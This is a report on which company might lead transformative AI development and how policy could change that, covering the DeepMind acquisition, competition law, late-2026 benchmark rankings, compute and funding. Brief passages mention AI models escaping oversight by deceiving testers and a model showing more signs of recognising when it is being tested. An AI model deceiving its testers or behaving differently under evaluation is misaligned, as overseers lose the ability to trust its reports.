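# Which company might lead transformative AI development, and how policy could change that

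## The question and the terms it needs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody has built it yet, but a few companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, are trying. Governments influence which company gets there first, often without meaning to, when they approve or block takeovers, sue monopolists, write safety rules, sign contracts, license chip exports and grant permits for power plants. People disagree about whether any of this makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

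Google's purchase of DeepMind is a good case to start from. DeepMind was a London start-up, founded in 2010, with no product to sell. Its researchers had built a system that taught itself to play seven Atari games. Google bought it in January 2014. eWeek's *Google Adds Yet Another AI Acquisition in UK’s DeepMind* (2014) gives the price as about $400 million, while *Acquiring AI Companies* (Corrigan, Luong and Schoeberl, 2024) gives it as $650 million. In 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain. The resulting laboratory, Google DeepMind, makes the Gemini models, and Corrigan and colleagues call it the "epicenter" of the company's AI work.

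Probably no competition authority examined Google's purchase of DeepMind. The evidence is good for the European Commission, but for the United States and the United Kingdom it is mostly one forum post. *Google's Hidden Empire* (Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson, 2025) counts four Commission reviews among Google's more than 250 acquisitions since 2004, and DeepMind is not one of the four. The forum post, *Should we break up Google DeepMind?* (Hillebrandt, 2024), says that neither the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) nor Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at the deal, because AI start-ups have high value but low revenue and so escape the tests that trigger a review. (The CMA took over merger work only in April 2014, so the responsible British body at the time was the Office of Fair Trading.) The FTC's *Granting of Request for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2014), which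 lists the mergers that American agencies cleared ahead of schedule that January, has no entry for Google or DeepMind, but Google could have filed for review without getting early clearance.

Now suppose that some authority had looked, and had blocked the deal. What would be different today?

People tend to conflate two questions about what would have happened if Google had not bought DeepMind. The first is which company would be ahead. That depends on whether Google would still have a model as good as Gemini, and whether DeepMind would have found money and computing power elsewhere or been bought by another large company a year later. Corrigan and colleagues think it impossible to know what would have happened, though they find it hard to imagine Alphabet better off without DeepMind. The second question is how dangerous the situation would be. Someone certain that Google would now be a year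 behind would still have to work out which company would be in front, how careful that company is, and how an independent DeepMind would have affected everyone else's behaviour.

The *question of leadership* is how policy changes which company is ahead, and by how much. The *question of risk* is how the leader's identity and the number of its rivals change the chance of a catastrophe. These questions need separate answers because a policy can affect leadership and risk differently. A safety rule that binds every developer equally might lower the risk without changing the order of the companies. A court order that delays Google by six months might put a company with much the same safety practices in front, with little effect on the risk. A blocked merger weakens the would-be buyer but also leaves one more independent developer in the field, and those two effects could change the risk in opposite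 directions.

Hillebrandt's post is an example of how easily the question of risk gets left out. Hillebrandt argues that regulators should review the DeepMind purchase and consider undoing it, on grounds that include market dominance, tax avoidance, harm to consumers and national security, but not the risk of an AI catastrophe. A competition complaint does not need to cover that risk, but a reader could accept every point in this one and still not know whether undoing the purchase would make the world safer.

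Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives a fairly standard list of what would count as a catastrophe: AI models that help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; models that escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving their testers; and access to powerful models by states or groups that the developer never authorised. A company or government using AI to seize power also belongs on the list. Felstead believes that commercial rivalry makes such outcomes more likely, because a developer that stops to test its model may fall behind one that doesn't. This pressure on rival developers to give up safety for speed is usually called *race dynamics*.

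### Transformative AI

The term comes from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a category that depended on what AI does to the world and left aside whether it thinks or feels like a person. His short definition covers any AI that brings about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Since that leaves a lot to judgment, he added a longer one, under which a system qualifies if it meets any of these conditions:

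- It can do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that then drives a transition of that size.
- It can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, without human help and at roughly what it would cost to employ people.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

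Karnofsky notes that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he expects that anything meeting the longer one would very likely meet the shorter. Both are looser than the better-known terms. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines *superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A system that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments, but do little else, would be neither AGI nor superintelligence. It might still be transformative if it sped up technological development enough.

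The Centre for the Governance of AI reused the definition in 2018, according to the reference page *Transformative AI*. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* (2019), reports that most people who encounter the phrase imagine something much smaller than what it means, perhaps because of talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those charts, the change that followed the original industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four existing definitions and judged all of them somewhat ambiguous.

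"First to transformative AI" can mean the first company to have such a system or the company whose systems actually change the economy, and these may not be the same company. A company could meet Karnofsky's condition about science with a model it has shown to nobody outside. The condition about jobs and wages concerns what AI systems can do and at what cost, but an actual change in the economy would also need data centres, customers, time and probably the products of several companies. Having the system is usually what matters for risk, since many of the dangers on Felstead's list begin before a model is on sale.

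### Developers, leads and concentration

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The boundary is loose. Felstead uses the phrase "frontier AI labs" without defining it legally, and competition law has no such category. The rest of this report focuses mainly on frontier developers.

| Developer | Who owns or controls it |
|---|---|
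| Google DeepMind | Alphabet owns it outright |
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation controls the for-profit company; Microsoft is a large investor |
| Anthropic | An independent company with its own board; Alphabet and Amazon are investors |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg controls it through shares with extra votes |
| xAI | Elon Musk controls it |
| DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who also co-founded the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, controls it |

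Google and Alphabet are nearly interchangeable here. Google set up Alphabet as a holding company in 2015, after buying DeepMind, and Blankertz and colleagues note that operations remain mainly with Google.

*Compute* is the processing power that a developer uses to train and run its models. It requires specialised chips, data centres to house them and electricity to run them. Some developers rent compute from a cloud company, while others, such as Alphabet, own it. Alphabet also designs its own chips, called Tensor Processing Units. Vipra and Korinek (2023) point out in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that a large technology company can supply itself with compute at less than the market price and so develop models more cheaply than its competitors.

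The *lead* is how far the first developer is ahead of the second, and it is most naturally measured in months of progress. If one company finishes a model in January and its nearest rival has nothing as capable until May, the lead is four months. Months are easier to reason with than test scores because a lead is useful largely for the time it gives a company to sell without competition, or to check a model before another company releases one like it. Measuring in months can mislead, however, because a company may hold back its best model, so the lead that outsiders see is not always the real one. Also, if progress speeds up, a four-month lead represents a much larger gap in capability than it did before.

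*Concentration* is the degree to which frontier development is limited to a few independent developers. It differs from the lead. Two companies could be the only ones at the frontier and be about equally advanced, which is high concentration with almost no lead, or one company could be a year ahead of a crowded field. Arguments about race dynamics often depend on which of these situations is assumed.

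The word "independent" in that definition is hard to apply. Alphabet owns one developer in the table and has invested in another, Anthropic. If Anthropic depends on Alphabet for money or computing power, counting the two as full rivals overstates how many separate decisions are being made. Fortune (2024) reported that by April 2024 the FTC had opened inquiries into the AI partnerships of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, and the CMA had a separate early investigation into Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. On 19 November 2024 the CMA decided that Alphabet's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for investigation under British merger law (CMA, *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry*, 2024).

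How concentrated the AI industry looks also depends on what one counts. Corrigan and colleagues found 1,446 different buyers behind 2,010 acquisitions of AI companies between 2014 and 2023, and 82 percent of those buyers bought only one. They call the industry "relatively diffuse" on that evidence. But their count includes any firm that a commercial database labels as AI, and it leaves out purchases of less than a whole company, such as Alphabet's minority investment in Anthropic. An industry with thousands of firms can still have only five or six at the frontier. Corrigan and colleagues warn that competition may differ widely between parts of the sector, and that one purchase, such as DeepMind, can have an outsized effect. There are even fewer companies further up the supply chain. Felstead describes the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as having a near monopoly over advanced chips, and the Dutch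 company ASML as having a near-total one over the machines that print them.

### What competition law forbids

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, is the law against monopolisation, harmful mergers and agreements between rivals. The main US rules are in the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act of 1914.

*Monopolisation*, under section 2 of the Sherman Act, is the offence of winning or keeping monopoly power by improper means, for example by tying up the channels through which a competitor would reach its customers. Being a monopoly is not in itself an offence. American courts have found Google liable for monopolisation twice, in 2024 over internet search and in 2025 over advertising technology.

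*Merger control* is the power to examine, block or attach conditions to acquisitions. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits *harmful mergers*, which are acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" or to push a market towards monopoly. The word "may" lets the government act before the harm occurs, but it must still persuade a court with a forecast, and forecasts about young technologies are hard. Buyers must give the authorities advance notice of certain deals and wait a set time before completing them.

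*Agreements between rivals* come under section 1 of the Sherman Act. Courts normally condemn a few kinds outright, chiefly agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. A company that slows down on its own breaks no rule because it has made no agreement. But if two companies promise each other to stop training larger models for six months, they may well have agreed to restrict output, which Felstead sees as a considerable legal risk.

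The Department of Justice and the FTC enforce these rules, but state attorneys-general and private companies can too, so a friendly administration in Washington can't by itself guarantee that a deal or an agreement is safe from challenge. The European Union has close equivalents in Articles 101 (agreements) and 102 (abuse of a dominant position) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and in its Merger Regulation. The United Kingdom has them in the Competition Act 1998 and, for mergers, the Enterprise Act 2002. Unusually, the British rules don't require companies to tell the CMA about a merger, according to Legal 500, a guide to law firms and legal systems, so the authority has to decide for itself to step in.

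These statutes exist to protect competition. Felstead lists the benefits competition should bring, including lower prices, more choice, better wages and better products, and the Department of Justice's *Merger Guidelines* describe the statutes as part of a national policy to promote "open and fair competition". Legislators did not write them to reduce the risk of catastrophe, so any increase or decrease they cause in that risk is a by-product.

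In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a professional society of engineers whose ethics code stopped members from bidding against each other on price. The society had argued that engineers who had to compete on price would cut corners, making bridges and buildings less safe. According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the Court reasoned that Congress had already made a "basic policy" decision to protect competition. The society's argument is uncomfortably close to the one an AI developer would want to make about race dynamics.

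Competition law can take some account of safety. If customers prefer a reliable model to an erratic one, then reliability is part of quality, and a merger that removed the pressure to offer it could count as harmful. But this covers only harm that buyers care about when they choose a product. Most victims of a pandemic that somebody designed with a model's help would never have bought anything from its developer, so nothing in the market would make prices reflect the harm to them.

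An American or European official reviewing the purchase of DeepMind in 2014 would have had to identify which market it affected, and DeepMind was not selling anything. The official would probably have cleared the deal. Blankertz and colleagues, who want far tougher enforcement, doubt for a related reason that lower thresholds for review would help much by themselves. They think the economic tests that officials apply are so narrow that harmful deals pass anyway.

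Governments that want to stop an AI deal on other grounds have separate powers, mostly recent or recently strengthened. In the United States, a committee on foreign investment reviews foreign purchases for threats to national security, and Corrigan and colleagues report that it has examined AI deals more closely. Britain passed a National Security and Investment Act in 2021. Corrigan and colleagues link the closer scrutiny there to a belief in government that losing DeepMind may have set back Britain's AI industry. The act reaches back only to deals from late 2020 onwards, so it does not cover the earlier sale of DeepMind.

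## Which companies are ahead at the end of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest AI models that outsiders can test, and they are so close that which one is ahead depends on the test. All three released new flagship models within ten days. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and Google's Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. The three companies lead Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company) and several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models.

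These were the leaders on five measures in the second half of November:

| Measure | What it tests | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Office work, coding, science and general knowledge | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks combined into one scale | Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, level |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games that come without instructions | GPT-6.2 Astra |
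| GDPx | Professional tasks in eleven high-value fields | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | Programming, with each company's own agent software | Google's Gemini 4 Neon, by about a point |

### What the rankings measure

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index, giving equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in late October, tests with private questions or answers make up 60 percent of the index, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test material. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 came first with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second with 62, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*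 (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. A day later, Google's Gemini 4 Neon took third place with 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

Those scores come from expensive settings. Developers let users choose how much computation a model spends on a task, and Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much. That 23-point difference is larger than the 5 points separating first place from fourth. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 at one notch below its maximum only ties with Astra, at 62.

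Changing the tests can also reorder the companies. On 30 September, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied GPT-6 Astra at 53 on the index, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced that Google was back among the top three laboratories. Four weeks later, on the new version of the index, Argon scored 50 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Artificial Analysis had removed three tests, added two and revised three more, which seems to explain most of the change.

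The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research institute Epoch AI, is meant to compare models over time on a single scale. In its original form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of s × (C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. A benchmark on which every leading model scores near the maximum adds little information about which is best, because the curve is flat there. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version that better estimates how uncertain each comparison is.

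A model's overall score can hide where it is strongest. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Anyone who expects AI to become transformative by automating AI research might reasonably care more about the software engineering scores, since much of that research is programming.

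ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into small games and tests whether it can work out the rules and the goal. Results depend heavily on the *harness*, the software around the model that passes it information and manages what it remembers. The foundation has a standard harness and a "provider adapter", which uses features that the model's developer designed. According to foundation results quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with the adapter, which no model had done before, and 70.3 percent on the standard harness. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 98.2 and 54.9 percent. Switching harnesses changed Sol's score by 43 points, far more than the 15-point gap between the two models on the standard harness. The standard scores are better for comparing companies because they are like-for-like, though the adapter scores may be a better guide to what a model can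 do with its own maker's tools. Neither score is strong evidence that a model can do a person's job.

GDPx is meant to measure something closer to economic value. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) picked fields in which they expect customers to pay for the best model, such as chip design, biology, quantitative trading and AI research itself, and left out industries like government and real estate. This is closer to Karnofsky's condition about science than a test of spreadsheets would be. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering. The 206 tasks are spread across eleven fields, with fewer than 20 per field on average, so the results for any one field are rough.

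Companies' own comparisons need more care. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5 percent of the cost per task. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model took over. The two models also ran at different effort settings. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* correctly claims first place on the Coding Agent Index with 58.6, but Artificial Analysis has two Claude models close behind at 58.

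Revenue and user numbers measure commercial success. A *revenue run rate* is recent sales, often one month's, scaled up to a full year. It shows what customers will pay for and gives some idea of what a company can afford to spend on its next model. But a company can raise it by selling large amounts of a cheap, second-rate model. Alphabet also earns some of its Gemini revenue through search and cloud contracts, where outsiders can't easily separate it from other revenue. User counts favour companies that give a chatbot away or can build one into a phone or search engine people already use. A laboratory that kept its best model for its own research might do badly on both measures and still be ahead.

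### From points to months

Epoch's index can be turned into a lead in months, because Epoch also estimates how fast the best score rises: about 14 to 15 points a year. The calculation is

lead in months = 12 × (gap in points) ÷ (points gained per year).

In September 2026 the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 was 2 points, which translates to a lead of 1.6 to 1.7 months, or about seven weeks. Another edition of Epoch's figures lists the two models at 167 and 165, which is the same gap. If the gap is off by one point either way, the lead could be anywhere from under four weeks to about two and a half months.

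The formula treats progress as smooth, but a company's progress comes in jumps when it releases a model, with roughly no change for some weeks in between. A lead measured just after a release is therefore close to its maximum. By late November, after Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models eight days apart, thezvi reported that Epoch rated them equal.

Points on the Artificial Analysis index don't convert in the same way, because the index used different sets of tests in September and November. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index in October to track capability over time.

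### How long first place lasts

GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch's index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay, at just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that, by Epoch's count, the lead had changed 17 times and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. At the usual rate, seven weeks of progress adds about 2 points, so OpenAI's September lead was ordinary.

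A company can hold its position longer than any of its models can, because the model that overtakes its current one may also be its own. According to ProPakistani, Claude Fable 5 took first place in 2026 with 161 points to 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, giving Anthropic its first lead in over a year. The top model had changed many times in between without being one of Anthropic's, though the company was still competitive.

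Google's position changed even more abruptly in the autumn. Before Argon, it had gone more than seven months without releasing a proprietary model above its lighter Flash class, and its best Flash model was 12 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index then in use. Artificial Analysis published a new index on 27 October with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on top. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Carbon took first place the next day with a score of 59. Anthropic moved ahead again when it released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. By 18 November, Google had released four models in seven weeks and was third.

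The gaps are so small that almost any policy that delays a company by a few weeks could change who is first on a particular day. A court order that delayed Google by six months would set it back about 7 points on Epoch's scale, more than three times the September gap, and would probably put it clearly behind the other two for a while. But Google's progress in the autumn suggests that a company with enough resources can close a gap of that size.

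### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

When Artificial Analysis published its new index in October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google's Argon came next with a score of 50, so no Meta or xAI model scored above 50. Meta and xAI can still compete on particular tests. Meta's Muse Wonder Full had the best result on GDP.pdf, a test of reading long documents. Muse Wonder and xAI's Grok 4.7 both beat Gemini 4 Carbon on AA-Briefcase, a simulation of office projects, on the day Carbon took first place overall.

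Chinese developers have been most visible through *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, published in the newsletter Transformer in April 2026, put the American lead in capability at about seven months. DeepSeek itself estimated that its V4 model was only three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

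The gap looked much larger on the October index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and trailed the leader by 12 points, whereas the best open-weight model had trailed by only 3 on the previous version. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights, and the best model that people could download scored 32, below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, an article in the Czech business newspaper Hospodářské noviny, argues that the new index suits expensive American models because many of its tasks are secret and deliberately ambiguous.

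A less charitable explanation is that some developers had trained on the old public tests, and private tests exposed this. That can't be the whole explanation, because AA-Briefcase also has private questions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Meta's, xAI's and Google's models on it in the October comparison. Kimi did far worse on scientific research tasks, scoring 34 percent to GPT-6 Astra's 63, and on a set of very hard academic questions, scoring 37 percent to Opus 5.5's 68. The Chinese developers seem close in office work but well behind in science, so the overall gap depends on how much weight each gets.

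Chinese models are also no longer always open-weight, since Alibaba didn't release the weights of its November model, Qwen4-Max. And a short lag doesn't show that a developer could take the lead. A developer can follow closely through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, but this requires another developer to be ahead. American officials accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distillation, though Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* says that nobody knows how much of Kimi's ability came from it.

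### What public rankings leave out

Public rankings cover only the models outsiders can access. Artificial Analysis tested Argon and Carbon while Google was offering them only to selected users, but it needed Google's permission. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 mainly to organisations it has vetted. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI also restricts GPT-6 Cyber, which PYMNTS reports found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during testing.

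Unreleased models are sometimes better than the ones on sale. In April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute rated OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.5 the most capable model on individual cybersecurity tasks. Transformer judged it about as good as Anthropic's unreleased Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack, or slightly worse. Someone comparing only the models on sale would have concluded that OpenAI was clearly ahead in cybersecurity.

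The most important hidden model would be one that speeds up its developer's own research. OpenAI calls its threshold for this High capability in AI self-improvement. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI describing GPT-6.2 Astra as the first of its externally released models to meet that threshold. The statement leaves open whether an internal model met it earlier. If such a model made research much faster, its owner could build a large lead before any public ranking changed.

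Rankings can also make a model look more useful than it is. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is one small research organisation, but the result bears directly on Karnofsky's condition about doing people's jobs. thezvi thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very intelligent but poor at understanding what its user wants, and he mostly uses the lower-ranked Opus 5.5. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, so its behaviour in tests may be a worse guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

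### Forecasting which company will be first

In 2025 the betting site Polymarket ran markets on which company would have the best AI model at the end of a given month. It settled them by the top score on a public ranking in which users vote between chatbots' answers, so prices reflect release dates and users' voting habits. A 60 percent price for Google therefore doesn't mean that Google has a 60 percent chance of building transformative AI first.

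Many forecasts of general AI predict when it will arrive but not which company will build it. A well-known question on the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, is when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Even if forecasters also had to name the company, the answer would be the first company to announce a system, and a developer might have good reasons to keep its system secret. Transformative AI would need a separate question, with a rule for what counts as being first.

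The present rankings help less with that question than one might expect. Imagine three equally strong companies, where each time the lead changes, one of the other two takes it at random. After n changes, the chance that the original leader is in front is 1/3 + 2/3 × (−1/2)ⁿ. If the lead changed every seven weeks, it would change about seven times in a year. The original leader's chance would then be within one percentage point of a third, so knowing who led at the start would barely help predict who was ahead a year later.

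This exaggerates how fast the information goes out of date, because real companies are not equally strong and a company sometimes replaces its own model at the top. Still, it suggests the rankings are decent evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the most likely to be first, but poor evidence about which of the three it will be. Anyone who favors one of them needs a reason to expect that company to keep producing better models than the others, such as more compute, more money or better researchers.

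## What gives a company the lead and lets it keep it

Compute is the easiest of these inputs to count, and Alphabet owns more of it than any other company. Epoch AI measures compute in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100s (a common AI chip) that would have the same peak speed. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Alphabet owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI also found that five American companies (Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rented abroad.

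But a company can develop frontier models on chips it doesn't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, some of it from Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each frontier developer was using at the end of 2025 for research, training and *inference* (running finished models). OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1.0 million and xAI 0.6 million. DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it may have been ahead of OpenAI or well behind.

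Google's large lead in chip ownership mostly disappears because the company uses so many of its chips for other things. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that, according to Google, about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. DeepMind shares the other half with products such as recommender systems. The split is blurry because some of Cloud's half runs Gemini for business customers, but Epoch's best guess is that DeepMind accounts for slightly under half of Google's total compute.

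It is possible to turn a difference in compute into a very rough lead in months. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America's sixteenfold advantage in training compute would give it a 13-month lead over China if Chinese developers could not train on American models' outputs. If every doubling of compute is worth the same number of months, then

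lead in months = 13 × log(ratio of compute) ÷ log(16),

which is 3¼ months per doubling. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, which translates to a lead of just under two months. Its advantage over xAI translates to about five months, and its advantage over DeepMind to two weeks, which is much less than the uncertainty in the estimates.

The formula is wrong about Anthropic, whose best model was at least level with OpenAI's eleven months later. Anthropic may have closed some of the compute gap by then, since *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts OpenAI's growth at only threefold a year. Still, a developer seems to need roughly this much compute to be at the frontier, and among the developers there, a moderate advantage in compute doesn't determine who is first.

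A stock of chips also loses value quickly, so how many chips a company can afford to buy next year matters more than how many it owns now. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If Google bought no chips for a year while the world total grew at that rate, its share would fall from a quarter to under 8 percent.

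### Alphabet's chips

Google's own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) provide almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents of computing power. The TPUs give Google another source of chips when Nvidia's are scarce, but both companies depend on TSMC for manufacturing.

The H100-equivalent may overstate what TPUs can do. Epoch AI warns that the measure works best for training, where raw speed is usually the bottleneck. Running an *agent*, a model that carries out a long task in many steps, depends more on memory and on how fast data moves between chips. Li uses a separate index for this kind of work in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. By that index, Nvidia's Blackwell chips provide about 73 percent of the world's capacity for running agents but only 50 percent of its peak computing speed, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Google's seventh-generation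 TPUs provide about 14 percent of the capacity for agents. These figures are theoretical, and when Epoch tested one Nvidia chip on a real model, the chip reached about half the calculated throughput.

Even Google doesn't have enough chips. It reportedly pays SpaceX, xAI's parent company, $900 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* (2026). That is about twice the usual short-term price.

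### Who pays

Until 2026 Alphabet paid for all this out of its profits. Its *free cash flow*, the cash from its operations minus its capital spending, turned negative in the second quarter for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). In the third quarter its operations brought in $42.3 billion and it spent $51.4 billion on data centres, chips and other equipment, a shortfall of $9.1 billion. A $5.2 billion payment for a 2018 European Commission fine had reduced operating cash flow, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026), and without it the shortfall would have been $3.9 billion.

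Alphabet has filled the gap by selling shares and borrowing. It raised $84.8 billion from share sales in June, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. In the third quarter it sold another $12.4 billion of shares and borrowed $28.7 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. It still had $265 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, enough to cover a $9.1 billion shortfall every quarter for about seven years. But the shortfalls will probably grow, because Alphabet plans to spend much more in 2027. Gerut puts the expected amount at $300 billion, up from about $200 billion in 2026, though CNA notes that executives did not name a figure.

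Amazon, Meta and Oracle spend more on equipment than their operations bring in, while Microsoft does not, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on investors. In the first nine months of 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic raised $95 billion. OpenAI then hoped to raise $30 billion in a round but raised only $11 billion, so investor funding may be getting less reliable.

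A laboratory has to order compute long before it knows what its revenue will be. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive said that if the company ordered a trillion dollars' worth and its revenue came to $800 billion, it would go bankrupt, and that expecting the technology a year too early would be enough to cause this. Alphabet could survive a large mistake of the same kind because of its advertising business, so it can afford to bet more on an uncertain forecast.

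Anthropic has bet heavily on compute. It has signed contracts worth roughly $800 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Once delivered, the five largest would together cost an average of $103 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. It can cancel some of the contracts, including the one with SpaceX, but not most of them.

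The table compares these resources. Compute is in millions of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The ownership figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are Epoch's, as reposted by longform.social. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026) gives the same companies' spending plans in Swedish kronor, converted here at about 10 kronor to the dollar.

| Company | Compute owned | Compute used by its frontier laboratory | Main chips | Money in 2026 | Main routes to customers |
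|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 5 | 1.6 | Its own TPUs, some Nvidia | $195–205 billion of capital spending, partly from new shares and debt | Search, Google Cloud, Gemini app |
| OpenAI | Very little | 1.7 | Rented, mostly Nvidia | $122 billion raised in nine months | ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | Very little | 1.2 | Rented TPUs, Amazon Trainium, Nvidia | $95 billion raised in nine months | Businesses, often through other companies' clouds |
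| xAI | About 0.6 | 0.6 | Nvidia | SpaceX, which also rents chips to rivals | The social network X |
| Meta | 2.3 | 1.0 | Mostly Nvidia | About $140 billion of capital spending | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp |
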